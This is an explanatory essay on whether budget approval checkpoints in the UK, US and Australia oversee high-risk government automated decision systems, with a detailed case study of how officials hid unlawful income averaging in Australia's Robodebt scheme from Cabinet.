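# Can budget approval checkpoints serve as real oversight of high-risk government AI?

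## How spending approval can act as a check on government AI

Governments use software to help decide who gets a welfare payment and whose tax return to check. Most governments make project teams justify large expenses to people outside the team before releasing the money. An approval gate is any point where a project cannot continue until someone outside the team agrees. A budget gate is an approval gate controlled by a finance ministry, a budget office or a cabinet committee on spending that can refuse the money or attach conditions to it. Many governments also ask for an impact assessment, a document in which a public body describes a system, its likely harms and the measures against them before the system is deployed.

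Whether spending checks stop harmful systems or mostly produce paperwork matters most for high-risk systems, which US federal policy calls "high-impact". Their output strongly affects a person's rights, safety, income or liberty. "AI" here includes simple rule-based automation as well as machine learning, because several of the best documented failures used little more than arithmetic. One was Robodebt, the unlawful Australian debt scheme that passed through a budget.

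### From proposal to launch

In Britain, for example, a team that wants money writes a business case, which HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases for Projects and Programmes* (2026) describes as the basis for a decision on public spending. It covers the reason for acting, the comparison of options, the purchasing plan, the funding and the delivery plan. For a sizeable project, the team writes the case three times, in growing detail, and each version ends at an approval point. The strategic outline case argues for change and narrows a long list of options. The outline business case chooses one. The full business case, written after suppliers have made their offers, fixes the commercial and financial arrangements.

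Departments handle most business cases internally. According to HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026), a proposal needs the Treasury's explicit consent when its whole-life cost reaches the department's limit, or when it raises other concerns, for example because it is "novel, contentious" or likely to set an expensive precedent. Such a limit is a threshold, the cost or risk score above which a project must go through a gate. In the default desk-based review, a Treasury spending team reads the papers, consults specialists and aims to answer within 28 days. Riskier proposals go before a panel. The reviewers then recommend approval, approval subject to named changes (conditional approval) or a "reset", which means rethinking the project's aims, schedule or cost. The Treasury may also withhold funding or cancel a project.

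US federal agencies usually send their budget requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, about 13 months before the fiscal year begins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process* (2025). OMB examiners review the requests and return their decisions, which can change policy as well as funding amounts, in a step called "passback". Agencies may appeal these decisions. The president then sends a single budget to Congress, Congress decides what to appropriate, and OMB releases the money in portions, often quarterly.

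The next step is procurement, the purchase of the system from an outside supplier. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities and found that five of the cities could not build AI themselves. Most of those cities' control over a system's design comes from choosing what to buy.

### Where an impact assessment fits

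A government can ask for an impact assessment with the business case, before signing the contract, or before launch. The United States tied privacy impact assessments to the budget two decades ago. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires agencies to write one before they develop or buy a system that handles identifiable information about the public. The budget director's *OMB Guidance for Implementing the Privacy Provisions of the E-Government Act* (Bolten, 2003) required agencies to submit the assessment for every covered system for which they wanted 2005 funding. The official who approved an assessment could not be the one who carried it out or the one buying the system.

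In Britain, the assessment tied to budget approval is narrower. HM Treasury's checklist for departments to complete before they submit a business case includes an initial fraud impact assessment, which a specialist fraud authority must check, but no data protection assessment or assessment of algorithms. Data protection law separately requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for risky uses of personal data, and business cases must satisfy the public sector equality duty, which obliges officials to consider effects on groups with protected characteristics. But a team can complete the Treasury's checklist without documenting how its algorithm might affect people.

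### Why put the check at the money?

Spending approval can act as a check on government AI mostly because the approval step already exists and comes early. A reviewer can object to an outline business case while the project is still a plan. The same objection would be harder to act on eighteen months later, when the contract has been signed and the workforce trained.

Spending approval also gives overseers leverage, because agencies can shelve an ethics board's advice but cannot run a programme without funds. Paul O'Neill, a former deputy director of the US budget office, called the numbers "the keys to the doors of everything". *The President's Budget as a Source of Agency Policy Control*, Pasachoff's study in administrative law, identifies seven levers that the office holds. Before the budget goes to Congress, the office dictates what agencies' requests must contain, approves their substance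 and keeps agencies from airing disagreements. Once Congress has granted the money, the office specifies how agencies may spend it and monitors their work. The remaining two levers tie the president's management initiatives to individual agencies and their budgets.

However, a budget office looking for savings can use its leverage to push an agency into adopting an automated system as easily as to keep one out. Pasachoff also worries that much of this work is opaque, and that technical-sounding budget decisions conceal policy choices. The public could see little sign that a budget office had blocked a dangerous system or insisted on one.

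The more basic worry is that budget gates exist to judge whether spending is worthwhile. That judgment covers more than cost. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the official manual for appraising proposals, counts justice, health and wellbeing as part of value, includes effects that nobody can price, and calls for analysis of how costs and benefits fall on different groups. An appraisal that properly followed it would count the harm from a system that wrongly cut people's benefit payments, but only if someone had spotted that harm. Until then, the wrongly withheld payments appear in the financial case as savings, so more wrongful cuts make the system look better.

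Timing is another weakness. American budget planning starts about 18 months before the fiscal year, when a system may be little more than an idea. British practice provides for a review before launch and repeated reviews afterwards, but among the major projects that the central infrastructure authority reviews, HM Treasury normally reserves the later reviews for the highest priorities. The Treasury can add approval milestones after the full business case and says it often does. But it defines the standard review of a running service as a check that the promised benefits are arriving and the service runs smoothly, so a system can pass while making bad decisions about people.

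Finally, the reviewer depends on what the applicant writes. The UK government treats over-optimism in appraisals as a "proven tendency" and requires teams to raise cost estimates and lower benefit estimates to compensate, but there is no comparable correction for harms the team left out.

### Four things that have to go right

A spending approval checkpoint provides real oversight of a harmful system only if four conditions are met. The system has to go through the checkpoint (coverage), the documents submitted for approval have to show the harmful feature (disclosure), and the reviewer has to recognise that feature as harmful (detection). Somebody then has to change or stop the system, after launch if necessary (power to act).

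Spending approval can easily miss high-risk AI because its thresholds are based on cost rather than potential harm. Johnson and colleagues found that cost thresholds let city employees acquire free or cheap AI without the usual purchasing checks. Their sample leans towards large cities, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem is in small ones. AI can also arrive in products that a department already owns. The *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), from the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, notes that mainstream software now routinely contains AI that users may not notice. It also warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. The "novel, contentious" trigger could in principle bring a cheap but risky British system to the Treasury. The Treasury makes the final decision on whether a proposal qualifies, but the department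 must first recognise that it may need to ask. HM Treasury confirms that spending that does not need its approval is subject to no central specialist controls, except one on advertising.

Grants are another way around spending approval. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo on federal grants, gives the example of money meant to protect public housing residents. Local officials spent it on facial recognition cameras, which they used to surveil and evict residents. The federal government had approved a grant for safety, and the harmful system came from a later purchase made with that money.

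Disclosure is weakest under self-assessment, where the applicant fills in the form about its own project. The applicant may conceal information or, perhaps more often, not have it. Johnson and colleagues list the information gap between governments and their vendors among the main unsolved problems in buying AI. The Federation of American Scientists warns that some grant applicants may exaggerate what their AI can do, while others may not mention it at all. An early assessment can also be incomplete through nobody's fault. Bolten accepted that agencies might have to update theirs before deployment to cover elements they could not identify at the concept stage.

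Reviewers can detect problems in a spending proposal only if they know what to look for. According to the National Audit Office, non-specialist leaders typically make decisions about funding, scope and procurement. Britain partly addresses this. Departments should involve the Government Digital Service in digital proposals, and the Treasury may reject a project whose team skipped such consultation. How much this helps depends on whether the specialists check for harm to the public or for likely delays.

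Before launch, the power to act is probably a budget checkpoint's main strength. Conditions on funding are harder to enforce, because for an ordinary project the department itself supplies the evidence that it has met them. After launch, withdrawing money can be a poor way to enforce compliance. Pasachoff cites the political scientist Terry Moe, who argues that Congress struggles to control agencies this way because a cut punishes a disobedient agency but also takes away the resources it needs to comply. The Federation of American Scientists reports that US agencies reclaim grants over procedural faults but almost never withhold funds from recipients who break the substantive requirements.

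### A worked example

Some invented figures show how these failures combine. Suppose public bodies plan 100 harmful systems, and 60 per cent of them reach the approval checkpoint. The papers submitted for approval reveal the harmful feature in 70 per cent of those. Reviewers recognise the feature in 60 per cent of the cases where it is revealed, and half of the systems in which they recognise it are changed or halted.

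caught = 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 12.6

The gate still misses 87 systems, even though none of the four rates is terrible. Suppose the government hires excellent reviewers and the detection rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Stage | Harmful systems left, detection at 0.6 | Harmful systems left, detection at 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planned | 100 | 100 |
| Reach the gate | 60 | 60 |
| Papers show the harmful feature | 42 | 42 |
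| Reviewer recognises it | 25 | 38 |
| Somebody changes or stops the system | 13 | 19 |

Even perfect reviewers would catch only 21 harmful systems, because 58 never reached them in recognisable form and half of all objections have no effect. If a checkpoint's four rates were equal, each would need to be about 0.84 to catch half of all harmful systems.

Multiplying the four rates is exact only if each is measured on the systems that remain after the previous stage. Multiplying rates measured separately assumes they are independent, and they won't be. An agency that keeps projects under the threshold probably also discloses little detail. If half of the 100 systems come from candid agencies, with coverage and disclosure both at 0.9, and half from evasive ones, with coverage at 0.3 and disclosure at 0.5, the averages stay the same and the total caught rises only from 13 to 14. But the gate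 now catches 12 of the candid agencies' 50 systems and only 2 of the 50 from evasive agencies, which need the check more.

The formula also treats every harmful system as equally bad and leaves out useful systems that a gate delays or stops. That omission matters because the National Audit Office argues that judging experiments by the value-for-money standards for established technology often sets them up to fail.

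The biggest omission is deterrence. Officials who expect a refusal may never propose the project. If the prospect of review led them to drop 40 of the 100 harmful systems, and the checkpoint then caught 12.6 per cent of the other 60, it would have prevented about 48, but its records would show only 8. Those records would look the same whether an agency abandoned a project or split it into pieces below the approval threshold. Distinguishing the two requires checking which systems agencies actually run.

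### Telling oversight from box-ticking

Box-ticking means completing the required document without any effect on whether or how the system is used. An investigator can check for it by comparing the plan before the assessment with the system that went live, looking for features the team removed or limits it added because of the assessment's findings. Bolten required each privacy assessment to identify the choices the agency made as a result of performing it. One unchanged system proves little, since the plan may have been sound from the start. But a long run of assessments that changed nothing, including those for systems that later hurt people, would be hard to explain except as box-ticking.

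A budget reviewer's satisfaction with the assessments it receives is poor evidence that the check works. *OMB* (2004), an article in the trade publication Route Fifty, reported that February that the budget office had received more than 300 privacy assessments with the 2005 budget requests, and that one of the office's analysts called their quality good. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) later found a much patchier record. Agencies' own figures showed that 16 per cent of covered systems lacked a complete or current assessment, and some departments reported rates above 100 per cent because they had counted differently.

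Bamberger and Mulligan compare two departments that were considering the same technology, radio chips that a device can read from a distance. The State Department's assessment for its electronic passport ran to a page and a half and discussed neither risks nor alternatives, though the department did modify the passport significantly amid criticism of its security and privacy risks. Homeland Security's assessments for a border-control programme filled 48 pages, set out threats and countermeasures, and matched the programme as the department proposed and adopted it. The department abandoned the plan in 2007 because it could not track who had left the country, which was its main purpose. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessment process greatly helped to expose this failure, but tests had also found the chips unreliable, so it is uncertain how much the assessments contributed. Both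 departments worked under the same statute and the same budget-office guidance, and Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference to expertise, staffing and culture inside each department. Even at Homeland Security, 76 per cent of covered systems had no compliant assessment.

A high approval rate does not prove that a checkpoint is a formality. Of two checkpoints that each approve 95 of 100 submissions, one might have officials who sign whatever arrives. At the other, reviewers might have spent months with the teams, during which 30 projects changed their design and another 10 were dropped before submission. British procedure favours high approval rates by design, because HM Treasury wants departments to settle expectations in advance and get proposals "right first time", and its panels for the largest projects do not accept a proposal that independent reviewers still rate red. A low rate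 would be just as ambiguous, since reviewers can reject many projects for their cost and none for their effect on the public. Telling the two checkpoints apart would require a record of early drafts, withdrawals and conditions, and a check on whether the running system met those conditions.

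## Australia's Robodebt: unlawful automation approved in a budget

Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Its software compared tax records with the income people had declared and calculated a debt from the difference. The central calculation was a simple division, and using it this way was unlawful, but ministers had approved the scheme in the federal budget.

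The case is unusually well documented because two inquiries have examined the officials' emails. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal watchdog, which published its findings in *Operation Myrtleford* in March 2026.

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, and it devised Robodebt. The Department of Social Services, which handled welfare policy and legislation, thought the scheme was unlawful.

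### How averaging invented income

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Income averaging (officials also called it "smoothing") divides that total by the number of fortnights in the period and assumes the person earned the same amount in each.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job, draws benefits for the other 13 fortnights, and correctly declares no earnings. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so the computer shows A$13,000 of undeclared income for the half-year she was on benefits.

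A simplified example shows how this becomes a debt. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and recipients lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above A$100.

benefit with no earnings = 600

benefit with earnings of 1,000 = 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 150

alleged overpayment = 13 × (600 − 150) = 5,850

Robodebt could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435. She owes nothing.

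The error doesn't affect everyone equally. Suppose she had instead received some benefit every fortnight of the year, earning A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the others. Her correct benefit for the year would be A$9,750. Averaging would put her income at A$500 every fortnight and her total benefit at A$10,400, so over the year it would show an underpayment rather than a debt. Under these rules, false debts go to people who moved between work and benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, makes a similar point about real recipients in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Many of them don't work standard full-time hours, and students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

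Officials had used averaging for decades before 2015, but as a last resort, after a compliance officer had contacted the recipient and the employer and still couldn't establish the fortnightly figures. The royal commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains what Robodebt changed. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. Under Robodebt, a letter told recipients to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce evidence, the system automatically averaged the employer's figure. Some recipients were asked about earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

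Even someone who logged on and truthfully confirmed the tax office's annual figure of A$26,000 could be given a debt, because the system could then average that figure. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those subject to the online scheme.

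### From an idea to a budget measure

The idea of averaging income came from a backlog. In 2014, Human Services had 866,857 unexamined mismatches between tax and welfare records from three financial years, but only enough staff to review about 30,000 high-risk cases that year. Averaging would let it process the rest without asking employers for payslips. When staff tried the method on cases from 2010–11, it produced an overpayment in 94 per cent of them. A high rate was to be expected because these cases had already been flagged, but one this high should also have prompted someone to check a sample against real payslips.

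The departments disagreed about the law from the start. Human Services staff believed that the Social Security Act already allowed averaging and that only departmental policy prevented it. On 7 November 2014, a policy official at Social Services wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation" and that he couldn't see how anyone would defend the resulting debts before a tribunal. The formal legal advice, which followed on 18 December, was a single, far weaker sentence in which a departmental lawyer wrote that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

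Social Services meant to withdraw the idea, but nobody there told Human Services before the Christmas break. By then, Human Services had drafted a New Policy Proposal, the document an Australian minister uses to ask Cabinet to fund a new measure. On its checklist, staff answered "yes" to whether someone had assessed the legal risk and "no" to whether the measure needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that staff had consulted any of the department's lawyers about the draft or the checklist.

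Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December. A week later he asked the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, for ways to strengthen the integrity of welfare payments. Officials put averaging at the top of their list and noted that its estimated savings of A$1.2 billion would more than cover the cost of every other proposal.

Social Services now objected in writing, and officials from the two departments argued about this by telephone on 22 January 2015. Andrew Whitecross of Social Services said that averaging alone could not establish an overpayment in any given fortnight, and could flag possible discrepancies only for people who had received benefits throughout the period the tax data covered. By Whitecross's account, Mark Withnell, the Human Services general manager responsible for payment integrity, did not dispute this. Withnell replied that his department lacked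 the staff to collect the missing information and would not achieve the A$1.2 billion if it left out the doubtful cases.

That afternoon, a Human Services official drafted a question asking the department's lawyers whether anything prevented it from using averaged income this way. Her manager told her to "just hold on this at the moment". Less than an hour later, Withnell sent his deputy secretary a new description of the scheme, with the references to averaging and legislation removed. The next day, Social Services had the statement that legislation was needed put back, though in milder words than its officials had first drafted.

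Comparing the successive documents shows how the legal problem disappeared, came back and disappeared again.

| Date | Document | Averaging | New legislation | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2014 | Draft budget proposal | Possible method | "No" on the checklist | Left blank |
| 15 January 2015 | Draft ministerial brief | Stated method | Possibly needed | A$1.2 billion |
| 22–23 January 2015 | Revised description of the scheme | Deleted | Deleted | A$1.2 billion |
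| 12 February 2015 | Minute to ministers | Included | Needed, on Social Services' advice | A$1.2 billion |
| 3 March 2015 | New Policy Proposal | Absent | Not required | A$1.1 billion |

The minute of 12 February, a briefing paper that asked for authority to develop the idea, gave ministers a fair warning. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that Human Services should work with Social Services on the necessary changes to policy and law. Eleven days later, officials had a proposal ready that did not mention averaging or any legal risk. It also contained a false assurance that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income or calculated payments.

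Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee, the group of ministers that decides which spending and savings measures enter the budget, approved the proposal on 25 March. In May the government announced it as part of a package called "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments". The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

### What the committee could see

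Robodebt went to the most senior spending committee in the country, and no threshold exempted it from review. Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the process therefore met coverage but failed on disclosure.

The committee's working conditions made ministers unlikely to make up for that themselves. Morrison's portfolio alone sent 51 proposals to that year's budget. Members worked through proposals in long sittings over six to eight weeks and relied heavily on summaries from the Finance Department. To a minister on that schedule, an overpayment recovery measure that saved A$1.1 billion and needed no legislation would have looked like one of the easier decisions.

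The committee did pay attention to the scheme's finances. *Finance tried to kill robodebt go-live* (Bajkowski, 2022) reports that, according to Cabinet papers released to the royal commission, senior ministers had serious misgivings about the scheme's financial assumptions well before it became policy and questioned whether Human Services' repeated compliance drives were value for money. These doubts were reasonable, since the scheme never came close to its promised savings. But ministers can examine how much debt a measure will collect without checking that the debts exist.

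The figures contained a clue that the scheme might not have changed much. Between the February minute and the March proposal, the supposed need for legislation disappeared, but the planned number of reviews stayed at exactly 866,857 and the savings fell by only A$100 million. If officers now had to establish what each person had earned in each fortnight, they could not have carried out anything like that number of reviews at the planned cost. The royal commission thought this made it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed the scheme had fundamentally changed. But a reviewer could see the clue only by comparing the two documents, and the committee was deciding on the proposal, which Morrison had submitted after signing the minute.

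### Two inquiries and the question of blame

The royal commission found that the omissions from the proposal were "apt to mislead Cabinet". The two inquiries part ways over who was responsible.

According to the royal commission, Withnell knew that the scheme relied on averaging and that Social Services considered this unlawful. He played a central part in wording the proposal, and he did nothing to make sure Cabinet was properly informed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he told two senior Social Services officials, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, that the scheme would not involve averaging. It concluded that he knew and intended all along that averaging would be central, and that he meant to mislead the two officials and, through them, their department. It called this serious corrupt conduct, but was not satisfied that he had intended to mislead the Expenditure Review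 Committee.

The difference is wider for Morrison. The royal commission found that he understood the proposal involved averaging, had been warned it was contrary to existing law, and did nothing to ensure officials prepared the legislative changes he had agreed to. It rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice when recipients didn't respond. It left for further consideration whether he knew the proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided an obvious question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded he had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

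It reached the same conclusion about Campbell. In its sealed chapter, the royal commission had found that she was knowingly involved in misleading the committee. In its public report, as quoted by the Goulburn Post, the commission made the milder finding that the proposal was apt to mislead and that Campbell "did not take any steps to correct that misleading effect".

The gap exists partly because the inquiries had different questions to answer. The royal commission examined how the scheme came about. The corruption inquiry had to decide whether each person's conduct met a statutory definition of corruption, and although it worked on the balance of probabilities, Australian law calls for stronger evidence when allegations are more serious. A minister who agrees that a scheme needs a new law, and then takes to Cabinet a version that supposedly doesn't, may have been careless or may have trusted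 his officials, neither of which is corruption. Clearing him is therefore little evidence of whether the budget process worked.

For budget oversight, the finding about Withnell probably matters more than the one about the minister, because it concerns a deception one step before Cabinet. Ministers cannot check the legal basis of 51 proposals themselves. They depend on the department responsible for the law to object, and Social Services had been objecting. LSJ, the Law Society's journal, reports that the department gave warnings about legislation throughout January and February 2015. Once its officials had been told that averaging had been dropped, they had a reason to stop objecting. The proposal then reached the committee without a visible dispute between the two departments, the one thing likely to have made a busy minister examine it more closely.

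The royal commission's view that nobody close to the measure could have believed in a fundamental change is hard to reconcile with this finding. Both may be right, since a person can set out to deceive colleagues who ought to have seen through it. Better disclosure between departments would be a useful reform if Social Services was fooled, but if its officials suspected the truth and let the matter rest, they already had the information a disclosure rule would have given them.

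### The Ombudsman's inquiry

A check after launch could still have limited the damage. The full online system started in September 2016, and by the new year newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first learned of the debts from debt collectors. Human Services paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry on his own initiative and asked, among other things, whether averaging was lawful.

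Social Services had had the answer since 2014, but it instead gave him a new opinion from one of its in-house lawyers. The lawyer wrote that the government could use averaging "as a last resort" when a recipient provided no information, but cited no statute or case. The royal commission found that the opinion was wrong and that officials had pressured its author.

When the Ombudsman pressed for any earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 advice with a cover story. They claimed that it concerned an older version of the scheme and that Human Services had since met the legal objection by letting recipients correct the tax data. But the plan had included that opportunity from the beginning, and the officials withheld the original request for advice, which would have shown this.

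The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this too was serious corrupt conduct. In January 2015 Wilson had been among those who warned against averaging. The royal commission had found that a second official, Catherine Halbert, also knowingly misled the Ombudsman, but the anti-corruption commission cleared her. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

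Deception only partly explains why the Ombudsman's inquiry didn't expose the scheme when it should have. The royal commission considered the new opinion and the accompanying story unconvincing on their face, but the Ombudsman still decided not to question the scheme's legal authority in his report. Human Services staff contributed a good deal to the report's text. In April 2017 he reported many technical faults but concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials used that report to defend the scheme against critics.

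According to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government carried out 220,439 reviews before early 2017 and 928,751 in the later versions of the scheme. By these figures, about four-fifths of the reviews came after the problems had become public.

Other warnings did not stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled in individual cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. Human Services fixed those cases but kept using averaging in others, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent Social Services a draft opinion against averaging, but the department neither finalised it nor acted on it.

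Litigation stopped Robodebt. Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019, and the government finally asked the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, for an opinion. The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period in question. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

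### What it cost

People went without food or fell deep into debt, and some died by suicide. The royal commission described recipients as "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Some were practically or psychologically unable to disprove debts they did not owe, so they paid them.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. That November, on the day the trial was due to start, it settled a class action for A$112 million. The lawyers later reopened the case because that settlement had not accounted for what the royal commission uncovered. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million on top of the first, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). It includes A$475 million in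 compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs.

AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without that exemption, compensation for miscalculated income could have counted as income. The article also reports that recipients were due to be paid before the end of 2026.

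SBS News puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. Refunds and the two settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion, more than the A$1.1 billion the proposal was supposed to save. The written-off debts are a different kind of loss, because the government never had the evidence to justify collecting most of that money.

### Would the new budget rules have caught it?

The royal commission proposed changes to how officials prepare budget proposals. The government accepted all the royal commission's formal recommendations, at least in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the budget process changes are now in force. It believes that these changes, together with those to Ombudsman inquiries, should be enough to prevent the same kind of corrupt conduct, and it made no recommendations of its own. Applying the new rules to the 2015 proposal gives less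 reason for confidence.

Recommendation 15.1 requires every proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, separately from any law needed to authorise the spending. That removes an ambiguity, but the 2015 drafters could still have answered "no", and some of them seem to have believed that no change was needed.

The requirement in 15.4 would have been more awkward for staff because it calls for checklist wording specific enough to show what legal advice there is, which risks it covers, and who gave it. Staff could tick "yes" beside a vague question about legal risk without speaking to a lawyer, but that would have been harder if they had to name the lawyer.

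The rule in 15.2 seems likely to have caught Robodebt. It requires officials to attach any internal or external legal advice on the need for legislation when they circulate a proposal to other agencies or Cabinet ministers. Such advice existed from December 2014, and even its single hedged sentence would have contradicted the claim that no legislation was necessary.

But the rule depends on somebody accepting that the advice applies to the current proposal. By March 2015 the proposal's text no longer mentioned averaging, and an official could have argued that the old advice dealt with an abandoned idea. Social Services made that argument to the Ombudsman two years later. The clearest objection, from November 2014, might also have stayed out of the file because it was policy advice, written by someone outside the legal branch. Human Services could have attached a January 2015 legal opinion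 that covered online notices and automatic processing but not averaging, and a minister skimming the papers might have found it reassuring.

Requiring officials to disclose all the advice they have would also give those who fear the answer a reason not to ask for advice. A Human Services manager had already chosen not to ask, even without such a rule.

Recommendation 15.3 adds a statement on whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal practice, has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. It applies only where advice exists, and "not reviewed" is an acceptable entry. Still, a review would probably have helped. The only opinion in favour of averaging came from inside a department that needed it. In March 2019, the Government Solicitor's lawyers examined a real Robodebt case and advised that averaging could not establish the debt. Clayton Utz had reached much the same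 view the year before, and the Solicitor-General did so six months later.

That record is the best argument for a stronger rule requiring officials to attach an independent legal opinion to any proposal of this kind. Because the opinion would be compulsory, nobody could avoid a bad answer by failing to ask, and its author would not work for the department that wanted the savings. Getting the opinion would take time and money, which would be excessive for every small measure but justified for a scheme that sends automated debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people.

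But an independent lawyer can only assess the facts supplied. A careful lawyer could have approved the March 2015 proposal because it gave an assurance that the way the government assessed income would not change. That approval would have been worse than no opinion, because ministers could have cited it to critics, as they later did with the Ombudsman's report. To be useful, the opinion would have to cover the system's actual decision rules and some worked cases, such as the woman who earned A$26,000 and then lost her job. Human Services had mapped the process by December 2014, so this material was available.

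Checking the costing is another, perhaps better, way to expose a hidden method. Recommendation 15.5 requires the two agencies to document the assumptions and data behind budget measures that check or recover welfare payments, and 15.6 requires them to give that documentation to the Finance Department. In December 2014, Human Services' own assumptions paper recorded that averaging increased the debts by 13.06 per cent. Averaging would have been harder to remove from the savings model than from a policy description, because officials would have had to recalculate the savings or invent another explanation for them. A Finance analyst who found averaging in the model would still have needed to know why it mattered, which is a good reason to have the lawyer and the analyst read the same file.

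If all this had worked and Cabinet had learned that averaging was unlawful, ministers could have dropped the scheme or asked Parliament to change the law. The royal commission thought that such a bill, which would have rewritten people's entitlements years after they had spent the money, would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and from the public. An honest legal answer would thus have moved the decision from a confidential committee to an open debate. The result might still have been bad, because the bill could have passed, and a lawful Robodebt would still have billed people based on wages they hadn't earned in the weeks when they needed help.

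The budget rules also barely address faults that arise after approval. Robodebt's builders launched the online system without testing its screens on users, and it sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. Letters went to addresses that were years out of date. None of this was visible in March 2015. The royal commission separately recommended that the government consider establishing a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness. Such a body would address these faults more directly than any document attached to a budget bid.

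Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the new rules are working. The royal commission also recommended ending the blanket protection of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet rejected this, arguing that ministers need to speak frankly in private. Legal advice attached to a budget proposal will therefore normally stay secret along with the proposal. Only a royal commission, which could compel the production of documents, revealed what the Robodebt papers had left out, eight years after ministers approved them.

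## The United Kingdom's digital spending approvals, ended in 2026

The ministers who approved Robodebt were working through a whole national budget. In Britain, technology specialists reviewed individual digital projects before departments could spend money on them. This checkpoint grew out of controls the government introduced in the early 2010s. The government abolished it on 1 April 2026, arguing that it repeated checks departments already made.

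The Government Digital Service, which sets technology standards for the public sector, ran the last version of the control. The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which the government merged into the Government Digital Service, ran the control before that.

### How the control worked

Under the Government Digital Service's *Digital and technology spend control version 6*, a department needed approval to spend more than £100,000 on a public-facing service or more than £1 million on other digital work. A request below the threshold still needed approval if the project's whole-life cost was above it, so departments weren't supposed to be able to avoid approval by splitting a project into smaller requests.

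A project team needed approval for its outline business case, and for the earlier strategic case if it was already spending money. It needed approval again before inviting bids, before signing a contract, and before each stage of development, from early research to a working trial version. A finished service needed further approval only if the department wanted to spend more on it.

Staff entered each project in the online system and answered a questionnaire, which the software used to calculate a "risk and importance" rating of low, medium or high. The worst answer set the rating. Low-rated projects could go ahead under the department's own procedures. The Government Digital Service was involved in high-rated projects, and in medium-rated ones unless the department had "earned autonomy", meaning that the central team trusted its internal reviewers. CDDO said in *Understanding the new digital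 and technology spend controls* (2024) that the system would give high-risk and high-value cases the attention they required and speed up the rest.

Reviewers then gave the proposal a second rating. "Assure" meant it met digital standards and raised no concerns about delivery, and "monitor" meant it had problems to fix. "Control" was for anything novel, complex or contentious enough to need closer review. The most contentious, risky or expensive cases could go to a Cabinet Office minister. The Government Digital Service aimed to answer within 28 days, not counting time spent waiting for information.

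Reviewers could approve a request, approve it with conditions, or reject it. A team had to meet its conditions before it applied for its next approval. This gave the control more force than a single sign-off, because a department that ignored a condition at the prototype stage would need money from the same reviewers a few months later.

### What the reviewers looked for

Reviewers considered whether a proposal was good value for money and followed the government's technology code and digital strategy. New services also had to meet a service standard. The control was meant to eliminate duplicate spending and to help "novel, complex and high-risk activities succeed". "High-risk" here refers mainly to the risk that a project will fail. Protecting people from wrong decisions was not among the control's stated purposes, though a reviewer could still object that a system would treat people badly.

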